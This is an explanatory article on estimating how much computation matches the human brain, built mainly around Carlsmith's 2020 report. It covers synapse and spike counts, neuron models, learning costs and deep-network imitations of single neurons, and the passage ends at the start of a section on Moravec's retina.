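# Estimating the computation done by brains, and whether single-task benchmarks can bound it

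## What is being estimated

A brain compute estimate is a figure for the computing power that would be enough, with the right software, to do what a given brain does. The mathematician John von Neumann offered an early one in 1958. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later plotted the growth of computer hardware against such figures to forecast when it would become "equivalent" to a human brain. Other people want the number to plan computer simulations of a brain, or to compare human minds with those of animals and machines.

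Some researchers count the brain's parts and the signals between them, then assign each signal a number of computer operations. Others find an artificial system that matches an animal, or one region of a brain, on a single measured task, and scale its computation up to the whole brain. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, found published estimates from 1e12 (a 1 followed by twelve zeros) to 1e28 operations per second. Part of the disagreement is about biology, but much of it arises because the estimators were answering different questions. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated that emulating a human brain would take 1e15 operations per second if the model represents populations of neurons, and 1e43 if it follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

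Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to define the question before answering it. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the study. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when AI systems would be able to do what people do.

### Neurons, spikes and arithmetic

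The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The axon splits at its far end, and each branch meets another cell across a very narrow gap. These meeting points are called synapses, and a human brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 of them.

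Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the mix of charged atoms inside the cell different from the mix outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels open, charged atoms rush in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that drift across the gap to the receiving neuron and raise or lower its voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to spike. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse". The synaptic weight is the expected size of the spike's effect on the receiving cell. Weights change with the past activity of the two cells, which is one way a brain learns.

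The basic unit of computer arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. The size of a job is measured in FLOP. The speed of a machine, or the speed a job requires, is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In 2020 a V100, a processor common in AI work, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 1e14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and performed 4e17 FLOP/s.

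Much of the evidence about brains comes from comparisons with artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, and a forward pass is one run of the trained network from input to output. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), which summarizes a longer report by Carlsmith, gives about 1e9 FLOP for a forward pass of the image classifier EfficientNet-B2 on one picture, so running it on ten pictures a second takes about 1e10 FLOP/s. A benchmark is a test with set inputs and a set scoring rule, used to compare different systems on the same work. A narrow-task benchmark scores one ability, such as sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

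### Enough for any task

Carlsmith asks whether there is some number F such that, for any cognitive task the human brain can perform, a computer could perform it with F FLOP/s. He defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs. His examples are reading a description of a complex software problem and writing working code within an hour, reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a review as good as the average referee's within a week, and answering a fresh set of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition perfectly in six hours.

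Let c(T) be the fewest FLOP/s with which any program could perform task T as well as a human brain does. A budget of F FLOP/s is enough if F ≥ c(T) for every task T the brain can perform. The smallest adequate budget is therefore the largest c(T), so the task that needs the most computation determines it, however little the others need.

Carlsmith assumes that ordinary, non-quantum computers can perform all these tasks in principle, which a few scientists and philosophers dispute. He does not assume that the brain works like a computer or performs anything resembling a FLOP. He treats human brains as interchangeable, which matters little here because healthy adult brains differ in size by a factor of about two, while the estimates differ by factors of thousands or millions. F does not have to cover an imaginary brain that combines the best human performance at everything. For tasks that also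 need a body, F covers only the brain's part.

### The old bridge

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what kind of answer we can get from studying the brain. Someone wants to build a bridge across the local river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists, so they examine it. If it is made of brick, they can count the bricks. If it is made of steel, they can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Suppose the answer is 100,000. They now know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but they have learned very little about how much lower the minimum might be, because they studied one bridge and not the theoretical limits of bridge-building.

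A brain is one example of a system that performs the tasks, so a sound estimate of its computation gives an upper bound on the minimum they require. A lower bound would need a further argument that no other design could do them with less. Carlsmith points out that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computation is enough than to show that nothing smaller would do.

Paul Christiano, a researcher then at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the gap might be small. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he expected that at least one of the brain's tasks both uses a large share of its resources and is done by a method within a factor of ten or a hundred of the best possible. If so, the computation that is enough for the brain's tasks is close to the minimum they require. He thought brains do such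 a wide range of things that some near-optimal case should turn up, and he gave examples from computing. A machine from the 1960s already ran sorting algorithms that were close to optimal. For certain logic puzzles, computer scientists broadly agree that a method whose running time doubles with every added variable is close to the best possible across all inputs. The argument depends on a single brain task that meets both conditions, and none of his examples is a brain task. Carlsmith reports the idea without having investigated it, and it would become evidence only if someone identified such a task.

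### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Suppose the old bridge is steel, and someone asks how many bricks it is equivalent to. Bricks can make a bridge, but the question has no answer until the person says what they want to know. Carlsmith thinks talk of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" has the same problem, and he sorts its possible meanings into four groups.

They might mean the computation needed to perform tasks, by any method. This is the minimum from the bridge analogy, and it comes closest to being a single number, but someone must first decide which tasks count and how well a machine has to do them. The minimum also depends on how efficient an algorithm can be in principle, which we can't observe directly in either a brain or an existing AI system.

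They might mean task performance by a method that resembles the brain's, but it is hard to say how close the resemblance must be. Simulating every molecule is presumably unnecessary. At the other extreme, a program could divide its work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, and then use the most efficient method available within each half, even one unlike anything in biology. The right standard lies somewhere between these, and Carlsmith found no principled way to say where. More knowledge of the brain might not help. Engineers completely understand the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor, yet there is no single number of FLOP/s for playing the video game *Donkey Kong* "the way the MOS 6502 does it". One could copy the transistors, the logic gates, the adding circuits or only the general layout, and each choice gives a different number.

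Christiano proposed that any such standard, when applied to a computer that does perform FLOPs, should return the number the computer performs. For a V100, that should be 1e14 FLOP/s. A standard based on simulating the transistors fails this test, because the simulation would require far more FLOP/s than that. Nick Beckstead, who advised on the study, suggested requiring that every state of the program correspond to a state of the brain, and that the steps between states correspond too. This excludes the trick with the two hemispheres, but someone must still decide how exact the correspondence must be and which operations count as basic steps, exempt from it.

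A third group also requires that some stated process of training or engineering could produce the system. Candidates include the first such system that people will build, whatever today's training methods could reach with a given amount of data, and whatever a search like biological evolution would find. Each process gives its own number, and calculating that number requires predicting what the process would find. Of these, Carlsmith prefers the first system built, because it bears most directly on when such AI will arrive.

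The last group consists of analogies with man-made computers. One can ask how many operations per second the brain performs, but "operation" has no fixed meaning for a brain. The brain opens and closes many more ion channels per second than it sends spikes through synapses, and it is unclear which to count. Carlsmith sees more promise in asking what the brain could do if an arbitrarily skilled programmer could use it. Its capacity would then be the fewest FLOP/s sufficient for any useful task the programmer could make it perform. For a V100, this gives the right answer, 1e14 FLOP/s. For a brain, one has to decide what counts as programming. Teaching a person through speech and reading clearly counts, but then the result depends on how people happen to learn. Altering the cells directly could amount to building a different device.

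Carlsmith therefore sets equivalence aside and looks only for budgets big enough for the tasks. These budgets need not be minimal or brain-like, and programs that do the tasks within them may be hard to find. This makes the question answerable, but the answer is only an upper bound on the computation required.

### What the figure leaves out

FLOP/s measure only arithmetic speed. A computer also needs memory to hold data and bandwidth to move it, and its arithmetic units sit idle when they have no data to work on. The synaptic weights in a brain simulation run by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more than he could store, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith isolates the arithmetic by assuming that a machine has enough memory and other resources, but not so much that it could simply look up every answer in a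 table. A chip whose FLOP/s match an estimate for the brain may therefore be far from able to run the system in question.

The figure also leaves out the computation needed to find the right program. In machine learning, the program is found by training, which involves running the system many times. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as much. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself to learn Go. Hardware that could run a system with human abilities may be far too slow to create one.

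The definition covers only the relation between inputs and outputs. It excludes consciousness, moral status, and the question of whether a copy of a person would be that person. A machine that met the standard might or might not be conscious, and the FLOP/s figure would be the same either way, which matters when people use the figure to assign moral weight.

### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith considers four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's neurons, synapses and other signalling machinery in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work an artificial system can already approximate and scales that system's FLOP/s up to the whole brain. The limit method sets an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed, using the brain's energy supply and the physics of erasing information. The communication method infers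 computing capacity from how much information the brain can move, and how far.

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that the tasks require more than 1e21 FLOP/s. These probabilities are his subjective judgments. He gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, for which he considers 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s a plausible range.

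In an appendix to the study, Carlsmith gives more detailed probabilities for models that have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its biological counterpart. Carlsmith puts about 15% on such a model needing less than 1e13 FLOP/s, 30% on 1e13 to 1e15, 30% on 1e15 to 1e17, 20% on 1e17 to 1e21, and 5% on more than 1e21. The probability that 1e15 or less is enough is therefore 45%, whereas the study's headline estimate puts it above 50%. The two estimates are consistent because the headline estimate allows any method, and a program that doesn't have to represent every neuron may need less computation.

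The reliability of the numbers depends partly on the experts behind them, who were not a representative sample. Carlsmith thinks the way he found them probably favoured those sympathetic to low figures. Some experts start with simple models of neurons that have had some success and ask for a reason to add detail, while others start with the full biological complexity and ask for proof that a simplification loses nothing. Because the evidence is so thin, the starting point strongly affects the estimate.

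The study dates from September 2020, and Carlsmith was still using its central figure, about 1e15 FLOP/s for a human brain, in 2025. He uses it in an essay from that year on the moral status of AI, which refers readers to the study for details. He gives the same figure in *Video and transcript of talk on AI welfare*, from a May 2025 talk at the AI company Anthropic, where he calls the topic "really messy". He gives it again in an interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, where he calls the question "gnarly". None of the three offers a new calculation, so the figure still rests on the evidence in the 2020 study.

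## Counting neurons, synapses and spikes

Most published estimates of brain compute use the mechanistic method and are calculated by multiplying a few numbers. Some, such as the number of synapses, are measurements. Others are judgments about how much biological detail a program could leave out, and these affect the total much more.

Carlsmith's version assumes that a neuron affects the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends to other cells. A program that sent the same signals in response to the same inputs could therefore replace the neuron, even if it modeled almost none of the chemistry inside. If such programs replaced every cell that matters to the brain's tasks, the resulting model would perform those tasks too.

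### The formula

Carlsmith's budget has separate entries for the effect of each spike on the receiving neuron, for working out when each neuron fires, for learning, and for every other kind of signal in the brain. In symbols:

Total FLOP/s = S × r × (t + l) + N × f + other signals

S is the number of synapses and r is the average number of spikes arriving at each one per second, so S × r is the number of spikes through synapses per second. Each of them costs t FLOP for its effect on the receiving neuron and l FLOP for learning. N is the number of neurons, and f is the FLOP/s it takes to work out when one neuron fires. For the human brain he uses these values:

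| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses (S) | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse (r) | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike for transmission (t) | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP per spike for learning (l) | under 1 | 100 |
| Neurons (N) | 1e11 | 1e11 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing (f) | 100 | 1e6 |

The low values give 1e13 spikes through synapses per second. Transmission and firing then take 1e13 FLOP/s each, and learning takes less than that, for a total of 2e13 to 3e13 FLOP/s. The high values give 1e15 spikes through synapses per second, and transmission, learning and firing take 1e17 FLOP/s each, for a total of 3e17. Carlsmith rounds these totals to 1e13 and 1e17 because the inputs are too rough for more precision, and he adds nothing for other signals. A middle case of 1e14 spikes through synapses per second, at 10 FLOP each, requires 1e15 FLOP/s.

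The entries match so closely partly because of how he chose them. He started from 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse, allowed 10 to 100 times as much for complications, and noticed that plausible models of firing and learning fell within the same range. The entries' agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among three independent calculations would be.

### How often spikes arrive

The number of synapses is uncertain because they are visible only with an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates range from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, and that range alone makes the total uncertain by a factor of ten.

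The assumed firing rate changes the estimate by another factor of ten. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average, but recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 per second. Even these rates may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

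The brain's limited energy supply also suggests that average firing rates are low, because a neuron uses energy after each spike to restore the mix of charged atoms across its membrane. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Carlsmith gives these calculations the most weight. If the true average were 10, the high estimate for transmission would rise from 1e17 to 1e18.

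### What each spike costs

In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by the synaptic weight, which takes one addition. Artificial neural networks multiply each input by a weight before adding it, but a spike is either present or absent, so no multiplication is needed. The addition doesn't have to be very precise. Estimates of the information a synapse stores range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, while a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

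A real synapse releases its chemicals in response to only some of the spikes that reach it, with a probability that ranges from below 10% to above 90% between synapses. A program could imitate this with little computation by drawing random numbers from a simple distribution, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain adjusts the randomness in more elaborate ways. The effect on the receiving cell also rises and fades over several milliseconds as channels open and close. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs circuits modelled on biology, allows 40 FLOP for this, while two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise it easily or omit it. No experiment produced Carlsmith's high value of 100 FLOP, which is an allowance that covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves a margin for processes nobody has identified.

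All these figures assume that a synapse requires no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and 1,000 steps per second, one FLOP per synapse per step comes to 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, and at least 999 of every 1,000 updates are at synapses that have received no spike. Carlsmith regards this waste as an engineering problem. A large cortical simulation from 2009 avoided it by updating neurons at fixed intervals and synapses only when spikes arrived. This works if nothing important changes at a synapse between spikes, or if the program can calculate the change afterwards in one step.

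### When a neuron fires

In a typical simulation, the neurons may take roughly as much computation as the synapses, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. The simulation recalculates each neuron's state at every step, whether or not it spikes, and there may be a thousand or more steps for each spike.

The model in Carlsmith's range that needs the least computation is a unit of the kind used in artificial networks. It adds up its inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. At one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, it takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1e13 FLOP/s for the brain. Izhikevich's model has two equations, one for the voltage and one for a slower variable that pulls the voltage back down. It takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model has several equations for the flow of different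 charged atoms through the membrane. It takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond for each neuron, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith considers the Izhikevich model a reasonable default. It needs about as much computation as simpler models with one equation, which cannot reproduce some common behaviour, such as the way many neurons fire more slowly over time under a constant input. In one test from 2005, another model that needs little computation predicted 96% of the spikes of a more detailed model to within 2 milliseconds. For real cells, a 2012 review found that simple models predicted only 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Those cells were in a dish, and the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites.

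Some of the best evidence for simple models comes from a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, which produces the rhythms that drive the stomach's muscles. Hodgkin-Huxley-type models with no dendrites reproduce these rhythms well. Researchers also simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit based on this one, and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced nearly the same rhythm. A model may therefore not have to copy each neuron exactly. However, Eve Marder, an expert on the stomach circuit, warned that most models still fail to reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of operation.

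The compute needed also depends on how often a program has to do the calculation. Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a period of time, then calculate all its spikes in that period at once. Sarpeshkar counts one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, or 1,200 FLOP, for each spike a neuron sends. If each neuron spikes once per second, this comes to about 1e14 FLOP/s for the brain, a thousandth of the figure for running the same model continuously.

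### Learning

An estimate of the computation needed for every task the brain can perform has to include learning new tasks. Some of the changes that support learning are too rare to matter. An adult human brain grows at most hundreds of new neurons per day by most estimates, and in adult mice only 3% to 5% of the tiny protrusions that carry synapses appear or vanish over two weeks. Changes in synaptic weights are a bigger concern because some happen within milliseconds.

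Neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain changes its weights, so Carlsmith estimates how much computation the known candidates would need. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the recent activity of the two cells it connects, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, works backwards from an error to find how each weight contributed to it, and roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed in 2016 that each synapse contains several linked variables that change at different speeds, which would help it learn new things without overwriting old ones. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that their model would need 2 to 30 times as much computation as a network with one number per synapse.

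Lennie's energy figures also suggest that learning adds a small amount of computation. The cortex uses more than half of its energy to produce spikes and keep neurons ready to fire. If computation were proportional to energy use, learning would less than double the total, but a chemical process that uses little energy can take a great deal of computation to simulate. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording thinks the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. The computation needed for learning would then scale with the number of ion channels, and 100 FLOP per spike might be too little.

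### Imitating one neuron with a deep network

The firing models above treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. But dendrites have their own channels, and some produce local spikes. In one study of living animals, dendrites produced 5 to 10 times as many spikes as cell bodies. An input's effect can therefore depend on which branch it reaches and which other inputs arrive nearby.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. A point model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs performs 1,000 additions and then one nonlinear operation, such as a threshold, which might take 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are grouped into 10 branches, each with its own nonlinear operation, and the results are added up at the cell body, the total is 1,120 FLOP. A dendritic tree cannot have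 more of these operations than inputs, so the total rises at most about elevenfold. This limit depends, however, on the point model processing every input at every time step. If it processes inputs only when spikes arrive, a neuron with 1,000 inputs, each receiving one spike per second, needs about 1 FLOP per millisecond. A hundred branches that each need even one operation per millisecond would then multiply that figure by about a hundred.

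Much higher numbers come from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020). They used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, including the shape of its dendrites and the channels in them. They fed the simulation random spikes, recorded its voltage and output spikes, and trained artificial networks to predict both from the input, millisecond by millisecond. As a check, they first tried the method on a simple point neuron, which a network with a single hidden unit imitated almost perfectly.

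The detailed neuron was much harder to match, and only a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer gave a good fit. This network scored 0.991 on the standard measure of spike prediction, which is the chance that a network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the study's home institute at the Hebrew University, puts the number of artificial units needed to match one neuron at 600 to 900. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass current only when the surrounding membrane is already excited and so make the effect of one synapse depend on its neighbours. Without them, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

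Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions per millisecond of the neuron's activity. This comes to 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron and 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain, which is 20,000 times the top of his range. He did not raise the range, because the work was new and a more thorough search might find a smaller network.

Three years later, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, fitted the same data with a much smaller model designed to resemble a neuron. It has about 20 internal variables that fade at different speeds, and a small network updates them as input arrives. It matched the accuracy of the seven-layer network with about 53,000 adjustable numbers instead of about 10 million. A second version adds up the inputs along each stretch of dendrite and passes only the sums to the small network.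 It needed 8,104 adjustable numbers, and a variant with 5,329 still scored 0.9915.

If each adjustable number requires one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the version with 8,104 of them needs about 1.6e7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.6e18 for the brain. This is about a thousand times lower than the estimate that had been the main evidence for a very high figure, so most of the computation in that estimate came from the kind of network Beniaguev and colleagues had used. The new estimate is still above Carlsmith's range, at 16 times his allowance for firing.

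| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1e2 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 1.3e4 | 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, no dendrites | 1.2e6 | 1e17 |
| Model with dendritic branches (Spieler and colleagues) | 1.6e7 | 1.6e18 |
| Seven-layer network (Beniaguev and colleagues) | 2e10 | 2e21 |

Simpler models did badly on the same data. A point neuron scored 0.912, although Spieler and colleagues suspect that the fitted neuron rarely reached its firing threshold, which would make the comparison unfair. The small model also benefited from using the layout of synapses along the dendrites, and its accuracy fell when the researchers ignored that layout.

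The networks in both studies imitate a simulated neuron receiving random input. A network that matches the simulation to the millisecond may reproduce details that make no difference to any task. Carlsmith also points out that needing a large network to predict a neuron doesn't mean the neuron can do whatever the network can, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn such a task.

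Recordings of neural activity support neuron models that need less computation. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) measured how much of a neuron's activity can be explained by its dependence on each input separately, ignoring interactions between inputs. Across several brain regions and species, these separate effects explained most of the variability, and the resulting model is mathematically equivalent to a common artificial neuron. Explaining most of the variability is a lower standard than predicting every spike, and the remainder could matter for some tasks. But the result suggests that, in practice, neurons may not often use the complexity that a simulation shows they could have.

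The formula also treats the number of neurons and the computation each one requires as independent, while a program could trade one for the other. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) investigates this tradeoff using the neuron model that Spieler and colleagues developed. It varies the number of neurons separately from their complexity, which ranges from units with two internal variables to units more complex than cortical neurons. Increasing either should improve performance, but with a fixed total number of parameters, increasing one means reducing the other. If fewer, more complex units or more numerous, simpler ones can do the same work, copying the brain's own combination may not be the way to do it with the least computation.

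### Human neurons

These experiments used a rat neuron, and human neurons are larger. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex average 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in rodents. More dendrite gives more room for separate local events. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports a simulation in which the human cell could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 for the rat cell.

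Human dendrites can also compute the logical operation XOR, which a single artificial threshold unit cannot. Some of their local spikes occur when either of two inputs is active but not when both are. An artificial network needs at least two layers to compute this. *Local processors*, a 2026 review of dendrites and AI, argues that understanding what the brain can compute requires accounting for the full shape of its neurons.

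These differences support adding dendrites to the count, but they are small compared with the gaps between neuron models. If the computation per neuron grew in proportion to dendrite length or the number of independent local spikes, a human neuron would require about twice as much as a rat neuron. Connections might matter more. *Of mice and men*, a computer reconstruction of these layers in both species, found more complex networks in humans even though the human cells are sparser, and attributed the difference to the shape of the dendrites. The formula ignores how synapses are arranged, so it would give the same total for a more complex network with the same number of synapses and spikes.

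### Other signals

Brains also send signals that don't pass through ordinary synapses, and many of these clearly matter to behaviour. To judge whether they would add much to an estimate that already covers spikes and learning, Carlsmith compares their speed, how precisely they reach particular cells, and how common they are. A slow signal that reaches thousands of cells at once usually requires fewer calculations than a fast one between two cells.

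Neuropeptides are large molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and change the behaviour of whole groups of neurons, with effects that can last for minutes. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of them. Each neuron that releases the hormone oxytocin sends out about one packet every few seconds.

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also contribute to computation, though biologists long believed they mostly provided support. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons near one to one, rather than the older estimate of ten to one. Astrocytes, the glia with the best evidence for a role in computation, make up about 20% to 40% of glia. In zebrafish, they accumulate evidence that the animal's actions are failing and then switch its behaviour. Astrocytes can detect a signal at a single synapse, and some respond to neural activity within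 about 120 milliseconds, though many other astrocyte responses take seconds.

Kording estimated that glia might double the required computation, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Their energy use suggests a smaller increase, because by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. But one human astrocyte may influence about two million synapses, and the computation astrocytes add could depend more on those contacts than on the number of astrocytes. Carlsmith's evidence on glia dates from 2020 or earlier.

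Electrical synapses are fast and precise, passing current directly from one neuron to another in less than a millisecond. They are much rarer than chemical synapses, and they are simple to model because current flows through them roughly linearly. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, noted that a program can treat an electrical synapse as a connection that updates at every time step. If each step lasts one millisecond and chemical synapses receive one spike per second, electrical synapses would have to be more than 1,000 times rarer than chemical ones to need less computation in total. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a worm, thinks electrical synapses could also produce complicated dynamics that need more computation.

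The electric fields around active neurons probably matter less. They shift a neighbour's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron is about 15 millivolts short of firing. The fields act on groups of cells, and it is still unclear whether they do anything useful in a healthy brain. If they do, simulating them in detail could take a lot of computation, because a program would have to divide the space between cells into small blocks and calculate the field in each one.

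Carlsmith adds nothing for these signals mainly because computational neuroscientists generally treat them as secondary. He admits that this could reflect old assumptions, or what their instruments can measure. Marder objected to the argument that slow signals need little computation, because slow and fast processes in the nervous system constantly affect each other. If a model had to update the slow variables as often as the fast ones, their slowness would not reduce the computation required.

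### Earlier totals

Older estimates used the same multiplication with different inputs. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 operations per second each to get 1e16. He also estimated the number of spikes from the energy it takes to send one along an axon, which gave 2e15. Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2e16 came from 1e14 connections at 200 calculations per second. His 2005 upper limit of 1e19 allowed 1,000 calculations each time a signal crossed a synapse, to cover interactions in the dendrites. Some of these totals fall inside Carlsmith's range only because they combine high firing rates with few operations per spike. The estimates also share a method, so their rough agreement is little evidence that the method is right.

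Sandberg and Bostrom instead gave a separate total for each level of detail:

| What the model represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 1e15 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 1e18 |
| The chemistry of metabolism (the "metabolome") | 1e25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to expect emulation to require a level of detail between spiking neurons and the metabolome, two levels whose compute estimates differ by a factor of ten million. The participants were self-selected, and emulation may require more detail than matching the brain's performance on tasks. Carlsmith found that the estimate for spiking neurons doesn't fit the method used for the rest of the list. That method would give 1e19 FLOP/s (1e15 entities, 10 FLOP per entity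 per step, and 1,000 steps per second).

### Why the count may be too high

A model of the brain may not have to include every neuron. Recordings show that about ten independent variables often describe most of the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons. One likely reason is that the brain uses many neurons to represent the same quantity because single neurons are unreliable. A digital computer doesn't have this noise, so it doesn't need to average it out. Lynn also found that each neuron's activity depended on only a few of the others, which suggests redundancy.

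Carlsmith says this possibility would be his first choice for further work, because it could make the total much smaller. The size of the reduction is hard to judge because animals in laboratories usually perform very simple tasks, and a group of neurons that varies in ten ways during one task may vary in other ways during the next. An estimate for everything the brain can do has to include all of these variations.

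Leaving out whole regions looks less promising. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one reportedly have near-normal intelligence. But many people without one have trouble with movement, and tasks such as surgery or calligraphy probably depend on the cerebellum. It also accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use, so leaving it out might reduce the computation by much less than 80%.

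Applying the method to a computer shows how large the error could be. The V100 chip has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip performs 1e14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Each arithmetic operation requires many transistors to switch, and the estimate counts every switch as a FLOP. The same problem arises in emulation. When programmers simulated the transistors of the MOS 6502, their program ran at about a thousandth of the original chip's speed on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster. The newer computer therefore needed about a million clock cycles to simulate one cycle of the 6502.

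Nobody knows whether spikes through synapses are more like the V100's transistors or its arithmetic operations. If they are more like transistors, dividing 1e15 by 200,000 would give 5e9 FLOP/s for a human brain, half of what EfficientNet-B2 needs to classify ten pictures a second. Carlsmith doesn't make this correction because brain parts and chip parts don't correspond in any simple way. The count could also be too low if a model at the chosen level of detail couldn't perform the tasks.

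## Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

With the functional method, nobody has to decide how much biological detail to include, because an artificial system's performance on a task shows that its computation is enough for that task. The hard part is getting from one task to the whole brain. In symbols:

Whole-brain FLOP/s = (C × n × h) ÷ (s × b)

C is the number of FLOP the model uses in one run, and n is the number of runs per second it needs to keep up with the brain. The human-level factor, h, is the factor by which the model's compute must increase for the model to fully match people on the task. b is the fraction of the brain that the region makes up. The task share, s, is the fraction of the region's processing capacity that is used for the task.

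Suppose a model uses 1e9 FLOP per run, runs ten times a second and matches human performance on the task, so h is 1. If the task uses 10% of a region that makes up 1% of the brain, it uses a thousandth of the brain, and the estimate for the whole brain is 1e10 ÷ 0.001 = 1e13 FLOP/s. If the task uses only 1% of the region, the estimate is ten times higher.

Engineers can measure C, and anatomists can measure b once they agree whether to compare mass, neurons or something else. Nobody has measured h or s, and s may not have a definite value. The formula also assumes that the rest of the brain needs as much computation per gram, or per neuron, as the region does.

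The estimate also depends on the task chosen. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes many spikes, but a computer does it with one FLOP, so the formula would give a figure for the brain that is far too low. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects is a fairer test, because brains evolved to spot food and predators, not to do long multiplication.

### Moravec's retina

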